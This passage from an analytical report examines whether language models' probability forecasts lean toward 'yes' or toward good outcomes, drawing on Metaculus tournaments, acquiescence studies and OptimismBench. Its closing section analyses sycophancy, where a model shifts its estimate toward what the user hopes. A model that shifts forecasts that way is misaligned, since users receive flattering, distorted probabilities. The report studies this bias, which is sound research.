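In a second experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 2 saw the human crowd's median forecast and could revise their own. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's first forecast with the crowd's median did slightly better than these revisions. The crowd may have known things the models didn't, or it may have leaned less toward "yes", but the experiment doesn't show which.

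### The Metaculus bots of 2024

A calibration curve shows forecasts on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. If forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point is on the diagonal. A lean toward "yes" pushes the whole curve below the diagonal, because events happen less often than forecast at every level. Hedging toward 50% tilts the curve, because forecasts of 30% are too high and forecasts of 70% are too low. The lower end then falls below the diagonal and the upper end rises above it.

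Hedging or a lean toward "yes" could explain the result at the start of this report, where events with forecasts of about 29% happened 12% of the time. Under the recalibration formula from the previous section, the two explanations imply very different outcomes for high forecasts. If the gap comes entirely from hedging, the slope is about 2.2, and events forecast at 70% should happen about 87% of the time. If it comes entirely from a lean toward "yes", the intercept is about −1.1, and those events should happen about 44% of the time.

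Metaculus described the bots' curve as "noticeably below" the diagonal and concluded that they had a positive bias. The bots' five worst misses, all on questions that resolved "no", are weak evidence for the same conclusion. In its report on the following tournament, however, Metaculus called the same team underconfident. Both descriptions can be right if the bots kept their forecasts too close to 50% and also leaned toward "yes". In that case, the lean is smaller than the drop from 29% to 12% suggests. Metaculus did propose a milder correction, lowering a 30% forecast to 20%.

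The bots also failed a consistency test that doesn't depend on outcomes. For example, Metaculus asked for the chance that the total value of cryptocurrencies would be above $1.5 trillion on a certain date, the chance that it would be above $2 trillion, and the chance that it would be in between. The last two have to add up to the first. Across questions of this kind, the professionals' probabilities for the parts added up to 1.02 times their probability for the whole, and the bot team's added up to 1.24 times. Most individual bots did considerably worse.

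Metaculus treats this as scope neglect, meaning that the forecasts didn't respond enough to the size of the threshold. Acquiescence would also produce it, because it raises two answers for the parts and only one for the whole. Suppose the whole has a true probability of 60%. Adding 19 points to every answer makes the parts total 98% and the whole 79%, a ratio of 1.24. But hedging by moving every answer a little over a quarter of the way toward 50% gives the same ratio. Hedging cancels out when a model forecasts an event and its exact opposite, but not here, so the mismatch between the parts and the whole is weak evidence of acquiescence.

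Another result from that tournament is ambiguous in the same way. When the organisers split a multiple-choice question into separate yes-or-no questions, the bots' probabilities often added up to more than 150%. With five options, moving each forecast a third of the way toward 50% would be enough to raise the total from 100% to 150%.

### Signed errors on 568 questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured the direction of the errors on a much larger set of 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received each question with its background text and had to reply with a number and no reasoning. All three gave forecasts that were too high on average.

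| Model | Brier score | Average signed error | Squared lean as a share of the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.183 | +0.118 | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.161 | +0.071 | 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.182 | +0.140 | 11% |

The last column gives the squared average error as a share of the Brier score. These shares are small, so the lean was not the main reason the models did worse than people. Removing GPT-4o's average error would improve its Brier score from 0.183 to about 0.169, but the Metaculus community scored 0.084.

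Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the questions are independent, each average is uncertain by about three points either way. Related questions would widen that range, but they would have to be very closely related for Gemini's +14 points to be consistent with zero.

Hedging toward 50% could account for some of the error. If 30% to 35% of the questions resolved "yes", as is usual on Metaculus, Claude would have to move its forecasts between a third and a half of the way toward 50% to produce its error of +7 points. Gemini would have to move its forecasts at least 70% of the way to produce its larger error. Hedging that strong seems unlikely, because all three models gave the correct answer a probability above 95% on 27% of the questions.

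In Spiro's calibration curves, when a model's forecast was around 50%, the event usually happened less than half the time. Hedging toward 50% wouldn't cause this, because it doesn't change a forecast that is already at 50%. Noise could cause some of it, because when most events are unlikely, many of the forecasts that land on 50% by accident are for unlikely events. The evidence therefore favours a real lean toward "yes" in GPT-4o and Gemini, with hedging and noise adding an unknown amount. The evidence is weaker for Claude.

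#### Could the models have known the answers?

Spiro ran the models in 2025 on questions that had already resolved, some as early as 2019, so some of the outcomes were probably in their training data. The paper treats a question as a likely leak if all three models were almost certain of the answer and correct. Without these questions, GPT-4o's Brier score worsens from 0.183 to 0.242, and the other two models also score much worse.

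Spiro argues that leaked answers push a model toward perfect calibration, so the true lean should be larger than the measured one. That holds if models remember events that happened and events that didn't equally well. But people write more about events that happen, so models may remember those better. Suppose a model gives 30% to each of ten events, three of which happen, so its average error is zero. If it remembers those three and raises them to 100%, its average error becomes 21 points toward "yes". Signed errors that exclude the suspected leaks would help test this, but the paper gives them only for the full set.

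Unlike modern forecasting bots, the models also had no news search, no chance to reason before answering, and no reminder about base rates or the status quo. The paper was published in 2026, but its results come from three 2024 models that were given only the question.

#### What the correlated errors mean

The three models also tended to make similar errors on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro takes this as evidence that the models work almost like a single forecaster, and contrasts it with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 reported for people.

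Part of that correlation arises because each signed error includes the outcome, which is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answer 30% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, even if 30% is the right base rate and neither is biased toward yes or no. A fair comparison would need the errors of individual people on the same 568 questions. The correlation also doesn't depend on a model's average error, so adding 10 points to all of its forecasts wouldn't change it.

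Averaging the three models' forecasts does not remove the lean. All three have positive signed errors, so the average is still about 11 points too high. With errors this closely correlated, averaging would also remove only about 15% of the variance around that lean.

### Do stronger systems still lean toward "yes"?

The best bot in Metaculus's next tournament, in the last quarter of 2024, did not lean toward "yes". Its maker, software engineer Phil Godzin, combined three runs of GPT-4o with five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped the two most extreme answers and averaged the rest. Metaculus judged the bot well calibrated. Its forecasts averaged 50% on questions that resolved "yes" and 24% on those that resolved "no". About twice as many questions resolved "no" as "yes", so its overall average was about 33%, nearly the same as the share that resolved "yes".

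Where the bot disagreed most with the professionals, it leaned toward "no". On its five worst questions, it gave between 12% and 23%, and all five resolved "yes". On its five best, it was also far below the professionals, and all five resolved "no". For example, it gave Nvidia a 3% chance of ending the year as the world's most valuable company, partly because it had the wrong figure for Nvidia's value at the time. The professionals gave 72%, but Nvidia did not end the year in first place.

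But Godzin's prompt gave the models the base rate of "yes" on Metaculus, 35%, and warned them that they had been overconfident in the past. The bot also searched the news and forecast related questions together to keep its answers consistent. GPT-4o's forecasts were about 12 points too high in Spiro's bare set-up, so the instructions and tools probably explain much of the good calibration of Godzin's bot, which was built partly on GPT-4o. The bot's results show that a good system can avoid the lean toward "yes", but not whether the underlying models had lost it.

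Bot makers were still complaining about the problem in 2025. One told Metaculus that positive bias had been "a major issue" and had tried to avoid it by submitting no yes-or-no forecast above 50%. This backfired because other bots answered those questions correctly and earned the points.

Metaculus later recalibrated the bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, which improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 on average, according to its review of its own research. Removing an average bias toward yes or no lowers the Brier score by the square of that bias, so if the recalibration did nothing else, the bias was about 13 percentage points. If it also corrected hedging or overconfidence, the bias was smaller. The improvement alone doesn't show whether the bias was toward yes or no.

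#### Near-parity in 2026

Accuracy has improved much since then. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team trailed the professionals by 20.03 points per question. Metaculus reported that the gap was down to 1.25 points by spring 2026, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put the gap at 0.26 points, a statistical tie.

A lean of considerable size could hide inside scores like these. On a question that resolves "yes", the score is 100 times the logarithm of the bots' forecast divided by the professionals' forecast. On a question that resolves "no", the same formula uses the probabilities of "no". Suppose the professionals correctly give 33% to a set of events and the bots give 43%. The bots gain about 26 points each time an event happens and lose about 16 each time it doesn't, so on average they lose

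$$0.67 \times 16.2 - 0.33 \times 26.5 \approx 2.1 \text{ points per question.}$$

That is slightly less than the 2.51 points by which the bots trailed on the yes-or-no questions of spring 2026, so a lean of 10 points could account for most of their deficit. The deficit could also have arisen without any lean, if the bots' forecasts were slightly less well informed than the professionals'. The same lean lowers scores more on very unlikely events, by about 5 points when the bots forecast 15% and the correct probability is 5%. Because the bots scored close to the professionals, a large lean across all kinds of questions is less likely.

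The average signed error would show whether models lean toward "yes" or "no", but a single tournament gives only a rough estimate of it. The spring comparison with professionals had 63 yes-or-no questions, so with a Brier score of about 0.15, the estimate is uncertain by nine or ten percentage points either way. Using all of the roughly 170 yes-or-no questions in the full bot tournament would reduce this to about six points. Detecting a lean of three or four points would require combining several tournaments.

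ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has far more questions, all of them yes-or-no. Half are generated automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The test compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that models had probably caught up.

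Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objects in *Not So Fast* that an AI system anchored to market prices will move whenever the market moves. If that is right, it also limits what we can learn from ForecastBench about a system's lean toward "yes" or "no". A system that stays close to the market price takes on the market's calibration, whatever its own estimate would have been. Its errors on the questions generated from data would be more informative.

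The newest systems show some signs of being more consistent. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%. He works with an AI forecasting company, and this is his impression, not a repeat of the 2024 sum test. When the GPT-5.1 forecaster in the previous section forecast events and their opposites, its probabilities still added up to totals far from 100%.

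There is therefore good evidence that models from 2023 and 2024 lean toward "yes", but we don't yet know in which direction the best systems of 2026 still err. Their scores are compatible with a moderate lean toward "yes", no lean, or a slight lean toward "no" caused by prompts that stress the status quo.

### People's forecasts lean the same way

Human forecasters have also expected too much to happen. Spiro gives the Metaculus community's average error for five topics, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Weighting the topics by their number of questions gives an average error of about +7 points on 191 earlier questions and about zero on 59 later ones. Across the same topics, the three models' average error was about +12 points. The apparent improvement in the human forecasts may be luck, since an average over 59 questions is uncertain by about eight points either way. (How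 closely the human and model errors match topic by topic bears on where the lean comes from, which a later section takes up.)

The human lean was larger in the US intelligence tournament described earlier, where untrained forecasters expected about twice as much change as happened. The Metaculus community is more experienced, and its forecasts combine many people's views, so we would expect a smaller lean.

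Even the ten professionals of 2024 may have leaned slightly toward "yes". Their highest and lowest groups of forecasts, described in the first section, are both below the diagonal, as such a lean would predict. But each group has only about 23 questions, so chance could easily explain the difference. In an earlier check of 64 questions about AI, Metaculus likewise found too little data to say whether its community was well calibrated.

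The human results suggest that the models may be expecting too much change rather than showing acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. The two biases look alike on most tournament questions, where "yes" means that something changes, such as a minister resigning, a price passing a threshold or a ceasefire beginning. When "yes" means that nothing changes, acquiescence would make a forecast too high, and expecting too much change would make it too low. One such question, among the 31 that Schoenegger and colleagues used, was whether Mike Johnson would remain Speaker of the US House until 2024. Tournaments contain too few of these questions to separate the two biases, and they rarely include both a question and its reverse.

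## Do models overrate good outcomes, or whatever outcome the question names?

Researchers who write their own questions can ask about both an event and its opposite, which forecasting tournaments rarely do. Comparing the answers lets them distinguish acquiescence, the tendency to overrate whatever outcome the question names, from expecting too much change and from favouring good outcomes.

### Do models say "no" too often?

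One direct test of acquiescence seems to contradict the tournament results. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts and concluded that they lean toward answering "no". People in surveys, by contrast, agree too often, by around 10% according to an estimate Braun cites.

The test used 3,394 questions in English, 3,453 in Polish and 755 in German, each in five wordings. The neutral wording offered two options, such as "valid" and "void" for a clause in a contract. The other four asked whether the clause is valid, whether the model agrees that it's valid, whether the model doesn't agree, and whether the model disagrees. The models had to reply with one word.

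In English, GPT-4o chose the first option (A) for 63% of the questions in the neutral wording but answered "yes" to only 37% of the equivalent yes-or-no questions. The other four models also chose the first option more often than they answered "yes". Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

These results could mean that models tend to reject whatever a question asserts. Braun argues instead that they favour the word "no" whatever it means, because four of the five said "no" in the "disagree" wording more often than they chose option B in the neutral one. But answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means the clause is valid, which matches option A, not B. For all five models, "no" was less common than their neutral answers implied. GPT-4o, for example, said "no" to 1,476 of the "disagree" questions but chose option A for 2,129 of the neutral ones.

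Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" wordings directly removes the need for the neutral wording. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of the two wordings of each question, so its "yes" rates for the two add up to 100%. The table gives these totals, calculated from Braun's counts.

| Model | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 126% | 96% | 127% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 120% | 85% | 117% |
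| Gemma-2-27B | 128% | 116% | 107% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 130% | 134% | 162% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 100% | 132% |

By this measure, four of the five models lean toward "yes" in English, and all five do in Polish. A model that read "disagree" as "agree" would also give contradictory answers, but that can't explain the largest English total, which came from Llama-3.3-70B. It answered "yes" to 38% of the "agree" questions, so misreading "disagree" would have produced a total of about 76%, not 130%.

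The drop in GPT-4o's answers from 63% to 37% is still unexplained. The neutral wording may itself have been biased, because it always named option A first. The prompts behind the table also always offered "yes" before "no", so a bias toward the first option could have produced some of the extra "yes" answers.

*Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2025) tested 16 open-weight models without printed answer options, using four models each from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families. One set of 2,100 questions covered general knowledge, such as whether an iguana or a trolley basks in the sun. In another set of 2,056, each question followed a sentence of context. For example, one question was whether Chao is helping Yan, after a sentence saying that Chao is making Yan's job easier. The correct answer was "yes" for half of each set, so hedging toward 50%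 couldn't create a lean toward "yes" or "no".

Bhatt and Ivanova counted each model's answer as "yes" or "no" according to which it gave the higher probability as the next word. With no instruction or examples in the prompt, all four model families leaned toward "yes" on general knowledge questions, but three leaned toward "no" on questions with context. Adding an instruction and two worked examples changed the MPT family's slight lean toward "yes" on general knowledge to a lean toward "no". The direction of the lean evidently depends on the model, the questions and the prompt.

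A forced choice can also make a small lean look large. Suppose a model doesn't know any of the answers and assigns 51% to "no" and 49% to "yes" every time. It then answers "no" to every question and gets −1, the lowest possible score on Bhatt and Ivanova's scale. If the same model gave numerical forecasts, it would put "yes" at 49% each time, and the lean would be hard to notice.

### The word "no" and the act of affirming

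A model might answer "yes" because it favors the word itself, because "yes" is usually the first option listed, or because "yes" affirms what the question proposes. Huang (2026) set out to measure these three influences separately in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. Huang gave 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with different amounts of reasoning, in about 1.35 million trials.

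Huang asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and separately whether it opposed it. A consistent model says "yes" to one and "no" to the other, so it should say "yes" half the time. Huang reversed the printed order of the options to measure how much of any imbalance came from position, then replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B, varying which label meant approval and which came first. Any remaining preference for affirming couldn't come from the word "yes" or its position.

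Claude Sonnet 4.5, run without extended reasoning, had the largest imbalance. It scored −0.91 on the usual questions, on a scale from −1 to +1, meaning it said "yes" about 5% of the time instead of 50%. The word accounted for −0.70 and the position for −0.21. With neutral labels, its preference for affirming was close to zero (+0.04), so it strongly favored the word "no" but didn't tend to reject what the questions proposed.

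OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna had nearly the opposite pattern. Without extended reasoning, its imbalance on the usual questions was only −0.08, so it would have passed an ordinary audit. With neutral labels, its preference for affirming was +0.42, meaning it chose the affirmative answer about 71% of the time. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.27 to 0.58, because the estimate used only 18 dilemmas. But the preference also appeared with other labels, such as 1 and 2, and at every level of reasoning Huang tried. Claude Sonnet 5 had a smaller preference of the same kind.

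A model can therefore be biased toward answering "no" and still give forecasts that lean toward "yes". A forecast of 60% contains neither word, so a bias toward the word "no" can't affect it, but a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes can still raise the number. GPT-4o fits this account. Its answers to Braun's English questions had almost no lean toward "yes", while its forecasts in Spiro's test were about 12 points too high. The account remains a hypothesis, because Huang measured moral judgments and nobody has measured the two tendencies separately, along with forecasts, in the same models.

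### Acquiescence in written probabilities

Some experiments test for acquiescence directly in models' numerical answers. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Jin Qi, 2026) studies simulations in which language models play people who influence one another's opinions. Each model receives a claim, its own earlier probability that the claim is true, and its neighbours' probabilities, and then gives a new probability.

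Imel and Jin Qi took 2,304 of these situations from a running simulation and reversed them. They replaced the claim with its negation and every probability with its complement, so 70% became 30%. The information was the same, so the answers to the two versions should have added up to 100%. For Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, they added up to 118% on average, as if the model added nine percentage points to the probability of whatever claim it was judging. The totals also exceeded 100% on 48 real claims from fact-checking organisations.

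Such inconsistencies can occur even when neither outcome is desirable. Imel and Jin Qi also built 24 small worlds with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. Three small models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, gave inconsistent answers about these worlds too. Switching to the opposite claim changed the probabilities two to ten times as much as rewording the same claim did, so ordinary sensitivity to wording doesn't explain the inconsistency.

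Results also depend on how researchers obtain the probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities for a statement and its negation missed a total of 100% by an average of 29 points when taken from the model's first output token, and by 12 points when the model wrote them out. Another system, Jev, missed by only about six points, but nearly all of that error was upward, with an average total of about 105%. The two systems deviated in different directions, so not all language models give totals above 100%.

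### Sixty scenarios and their opposites

*OptimismBench* applies the same kind of test to everyday successes and failures. Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios, ten each about study, business, daily life, health habits, public policy and projects at work. In one, the owner of a neighbourhood clothing store, who has basic computer skills, is thinking about selling online. A model estimates the probability that the online channel becomes profitable and, in a separate conversation, the probability that it doesn't.

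The prompt describes the model as an outside observer and tells it to estimate probabilities regardless of whether an outcome is good or bad. The scenarios give no base rates, and Cho and Koshiyama aimed for cases where a reasonable estimate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Their score, Skew, is the sum of the two answers minus 100.

Cho and Koshiyama tested 16 models from eight companies. Fourteen had positive average scores, from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative averages, at −5.1 and −7.7. Cho and Koshiyama call the fourteen models optimistic and the two Claude models pessimistic.

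These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, and language had little effect on them. In a comparison of 17 models in six languages, scores typically varied by about 7 points between models, but by only 1.5 points between languages for the same model. Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored between −7.7 and −9.1 in all six languages.

On 15 control items, the scenario gave the probability or enough information to calculate it. One item was about the chance that a playing card is a heart, and another was about an investor who funds 10% of applicants. The average score on these items was exactly zero, and Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the distortion appears only when a model has to construct a probability for itself. The result shows that models can copy or calculate a probability without shifting it, but it provides little evidence about whether they favour good outcomes when they don't know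 the answer.

#### What the score can detect

As shown earlier, Skew detects acquiescence, but a preference for good outcomes cancels out if it raises the probability of success and lowers the probability of failure by the same amount. A model scores zero whether it gives every venture a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure, or the reverse.

Cho and Koshiyama's own example shows the problem. A student has attended most classes and reviewed the material, but some topics still feel unfamiliar. GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing. These answers score −8, which counts as pessimistic. A 20% chance of failing implies an 80% chance of passing, so the midpoint of the two estimates is 76%. Answers of 80% and 28% would have the same midpoint but score +8.

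For six of the models, Cho and Koshiyama also report separate average answers about success and failure, from a smaller set of runs. These averages give the midpoint, which does respond to optimism. The last column of the table shows its distance from 50%.

| Model | Average chance of success | Average chance of failure | Skew | Midpoint for success, minus 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | +0.75 |
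| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | −0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | −3.3 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | +1.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | −3.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | −2.75 |

The six Skew scores cover a range of about 21 points, while the midpoints cover only five. The models also rank differently on the two measures. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 are optimistic by Skew score and Sonnet 4.6 is pessimistic, yet Sonnet has a higher midpoint for success than either of them. Haiku's positive score comes entirely from its answers about failure, which average 56%, so a model can be labeled "optimistic" because it rates bad outcomes as likely.

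The midpoints also can't tell us whether the models are too optimistic or too pessimistic, because nobody knows how many of these invented students pass or how many of the shops make money. All six models are too pessimistic if 60% of the good outcomes would happen, and too optimistic if 40% would. The differences between models are a little more informative, because every model judged the same scenarios. Gemini Flash 3 is about five points more optimistic than Gemini Pro 3.1. But part of such a gap could come from hedging toward 50%, or from acquiescence that affects questions about success and failure unequally.

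Not knowing the true rates also undermines one of Cho and Koshiyama's more specific conclusions, that Sonnet 4.6 underestimates opportunities but is nearly accurate about risks. They base this on its average estimate for failure being only about a point below 50%, which assumes that 50% is correct. If the true rate of success were 43%, Sonnet's estimates of success would be accurate and its estimates of failure would be about eight points too low.

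#### How much of the conclusion survives?

Cho and Koshiyama anticipate part of this objection. They describe Skew as a measure of internal consistency, not of error against real outcomes or human judgment. They use the term "compound overclaim" for models that rate both success and failure above 50%, and say that GPT-5.4-mini's score reflects joint inflation rather than directional optimism. That is essentially the interpretation given here, but it also applies to the other positive scores, because a score can be positive only if the two answers add up to more than 100%.

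A model can get a Skew of +10 by adding ten points to good outcomes and leaving bad ones alone, or by adding ten points to bad outcomes and leaving good ones alone. Calling the first case optimistic seems fair, but telling the two apart requires the true probabilities, which invented scenarios don't have.

The results are quite strong if the score is interpreted as a measure of acquiescence. Half the score is the average number of percentage points a model adds to whichever outcome the question names. The fourteen models with positive scores add between two and eight points. GPT-5.4 adds five, enough to move a sound forecast from 30% to 35% when "yes" is the named outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 subtracts about three points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about four.

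Expecting too much change can't push the total above 100%, because it raises the chance that a person gives up an exercise routine and lowers the chance that the person keeps it. Most of these models therefore show some acquiescence. It is less clear how much of the error in tournaments acquiescence explains, because forecasting systems usually search the news, and their prompts stress base rates or the status quo.

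The cancellation also affects some of the paper's other checks. Cho and Koshiyama changed the person in the scenario from a stranger to "you" or "your friend". The effect was less than two points in the models they tested, and they conclude that sycophancy doesn't explain the bias. If that figure refers to Skew, a model could make much more optimistic forecasts about a friend than about a stranger, and Skew would stay the same. Cho and Koshiyama also didn't tell the models what the user believed or hoped.

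Another check added one favourable or unfavourable sentence, for example that a founder has ten years' experience in the industry or has never run a startup. The estimates for the two versions differed by about 21 points for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but neither model's Skew score changed sign. The estimates should differ, because experience is evidence about a founder's prospects. Without outcomes, it is impossible to tell whether they differed by too much.

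### Recommendations and ratings of importance

Cho and Koshiyama applied the same formula to two other tasks in a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios. In the recommendation task, each model rated from 0 to 100 how strongly it would recommend an action, and then the alternative. Six models had negative scores, from about −13 for GLM-4.5-Air to about −70 for Llama 3.3-70B, and Mistral Large scored +5.5. In the other task, the models rated the importance of opportunities and risks, and all seven had positive scores, from about +16 to +42.

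Cho and Koshiyama conclude that models are cautious when they recommend and optimistic when they weigh opportunities against risks. But the formula still only adds up two ratings, so a cautious adviser who gave 10 to acting and 90 to waiting would score zero. Llama's −70 means that its two ratings added up to about 30, as they would if it gave 15 to each. That score reflects low ratings for both choices more than a preference for the safer one.

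The alternatives in these scenarios weren't always exact opposites. In one, a city council could approve a plan for bike lanes in its current form or set it aside for further study. Someone who wants the council to approve an amended plan can reasonably give both options a low rating.

There is even less reason to expect the ratings of importance to add up to 100, because a new business can have both large opportunities and large risks. Rating the opportunities 80 and the risks 60 would give a score of +40, but so would the reverse, so that score doesn't show a preference for the good side.

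The pilot suggests that a tendency to rate things highly doesn't carry over from one task to another. GPT-5.4's two ratings added up to about 110 for probabilities, 63 for recommendations and 121 for importance. A model's bias when it gives probabilities is therefore a poor guide to its bias when it gives advice.

### Changing how desirable the outcome is

Measuring optimism itself requires outcomes that differ in how desirable they are, and betting markets provide some. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions that other users write. It compared 6,150 markets in which users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would go to the gym three times that week, with markets about outside events.

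The personal markets resolved "yes" 4.4 percentage points less often than their final prices implied. For outside events, the gap was 0.9 points. Among markets at the same price, the personal ones still resolved "yes" 2.2 points less often than those on outside events. The overpricing appeared within a day of trading, even in markets where the person concerned never bet.

Some of the personal questions named an outcome the person wouldn't want, such as a relapse or an illness. Acquiescence alone would have made these markets overpriced too, but Chen and colleagues found no overpricing there. A strong preference for good outcomes should have made them underpriced. A mixture of the two, as in the bakery example, fits both results. Chen and colleagues treat this part of their analysis as exploratory. They also suggest that traders relied on the stated goal because they knew little about the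 person's habits, an explanation that doesn't require traders to want the person to succeed.

#### Wishful thinking in models

*Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models* (Yongsatianchot and Marsella, 2025) reports a more controlled experiment. The researchers kept the evidence the same and changed whether an outcome would be good or bad for someone. They might tell a model, for instance, that in 100 simulated draws from an urn, the average probability of drawing a blue ball was 50%. Across versions, drawing a blue ball ranged from highly desirable to highly undesirable. Since the question was about the same ball in every version, any acquiescence would affect all the answers equally and could not explain differences between them.

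The first experiment tested GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 on scenarios about draws from an urn, hurricanes, football, and quidditch, a fictional sport from the Harry Potter books. Each scenario stated a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. The models answered from no particular point of view, imagined themselves in the situation, or played a character with a name, age and job.

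In most conditions, the models repeated the stated probability. Yongsatianchot and Marsella found clear wishful thinking in only two models, and only when they played a character in a sporting scenario. When the stated chance was 50%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered about 67% for a desirable football result and 40% for a highly undesirable one. DeepSeek V3's corresponding answers for quidditch were about 63% and 33%. Optimism, measured as before by half the difference, was 13 to 15 points.

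Some of the low numbers may have had another cause. When the stated chance of a highly undesirable outcome was 75%, DeepSeek's average answer was 26%. This is very close to the 25% chance that the outcome would not happen, so the model may often have given that probability instead.

The second experiment used only the urn, with a stated chance of 50%, and added six more models. Some prompts told the model to consider human biases and let the character's emotions guide its actions. Others also said the character felt really hopeful. With both additions, Claude Opus 3 answered about 66% for a highly desirable colour and 36% for a highly undesirable one. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 62% and 39%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning had a smaller gap, at about 53% and 45%.

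A model that gives a high number while playing a hopeful football fan may be portraying the fan correctly, so the experiments are poor evidence that models are themselves optimistic. They aren't strong evidence against it either, because the prompts stated a probability that the models could copy, much as in the control items of *OptimismBench*. A better test would describe the situation without stating a probability, so that the model had to make its own estimate.

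*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) studies how models learn from results, rather than how they forecast from a description. Models learned more from results that were better than expected than from results that were worse, much as people in Sharot's experiment changed their estimates more after good news. This happened only when the prompt implied that the model was making the choices. For options the model hadn't chosen, worse-than-expected results had the larger effect.

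Both patterns make the chosen option look better than the alternative. This differs from a general preference for good outcomes, which should also have made good results count for more among the options the model hadn't chosen. According to the paper, uneven learning was rational in the tasks it used, so the effect wasn't necessarily a mistake.

#### The model's own prospects

Malberg and colleagues' 30 tests for cognitive biases include one for optimism, modeled on psychological studies in which people compare their own prospects with other people's. The test describes a good or bad situation in a business setting. The model estimates how likely an abstract person is to face it, then how likely the model itself is to face it. The model counts as optimistic if it gives itself a higher chance than the abstract person of facing a good situation, or a lower chance of facing a bad one.

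Scores run from −1 to +1. The score is usually the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so answers of 50% and 60% would give about 0.17. The average across 20 models was 0.06, or a difference of about three percentage points when the answers are near 50%. GPT-4o had the highest score, 0.14. A program that picked its answers at random scored 0.04, and nine of the models scored no higher. By this test, models have little or no tendency to expect better things for themselves than for others.

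Comparing a model's estimates for itself and for others cancels any bias that affects both equally. This protects the measure from acquiescence, but a model that is far too optimistic about itself and others equally would also score zero. It's also unclear what a sound answer would be when a language model estimates its own chance of facing a business situation.

Another of their tests is closer to the question here, although they classify it as a test of the illusion of control. In each scenario, an organisation has hired the model to supervise an activity that succeeds 50% of the time, and the model estimates its own chance of success. The average score was 0.14, compared with about zero for random answers, and 19 of the 20 models leaned toward success. But in many of the scenarios the model was also highly familiar with the activity or would be deeply involved in running it, which could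 justify expecting a better result than usual.

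## Do models shift their estimates toward what the user hopes or believes?

The biases described so far don't depend on who is asking, but sycophancy does. Suppose a company's founder and a short seller, who earns money if the share price falls, each ask a model how likely the company is to make a profit next year. The founder is sure it will, and the short seller is sure it won't. The model's estimate is 50% when it has no information about the user, 62% when the founder asks, and 38% when the short seller asks.

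The model looks optimistic in the first conversation and pessimistic in the second, so its average error over many conversations depends on the mix of users. If 50% is the right answer and four in five users are hopeful, the average error is

$$0.8 \times 12 - 0.2 \times 12 = +7.2 \text{ points.}$$

With equal numbers of hopeful and worried users it is zero, although every answer is 12 points off.

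Comparing a model's estimates for users with opposite views separates sycophancy from a fixed lean. If this model also added five points to good outcomes, it would tell the founder 67% and the short seller 43%. Half the difference between the two estimates, which measures sycophancy, would still be 12 points, but the fixed lean would raise their average from 50% to 55%. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) uses a similar comparison to measure sycophancy, with matched prompts that contain the same facts but opposite user stances.

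### How far should an opinion move an estimate?

A model that moves toward the user isn't necessarily making a mistake, because the user may know something. To judge the size of a shift we need the estimate without the user's view, the estimate with it, and the shift that the view justifies. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, gives the third. If $p$ is the estimate without the user's view, the revised estimate $q$ should satisfy

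$$\frac{q}{1-q} = L \times \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The likelihood ratio $L$ is the probability that the user would express this view if the event were going to happen, divided by the probability that they would do so if the event weren't going to happen. For example, if 60% of founders whose companies become profitable say beforehand that they're sure of it, compared with 40% of founders whose companies don't, then $L$ is 60/40, or 1.5.

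If the model's estimate without the founder's view is 40%, the odds are 2 to 3. Multiplying them by $L = 1.5$ gives even odds, so the founder's confidence should raise the estimate to 50%. If the estimate rises to 65% instead, 10 points of the 25-point increase are justified and 15 are sycophancy. An estimate of 65% would be correct only if $L$ were about 2.8.

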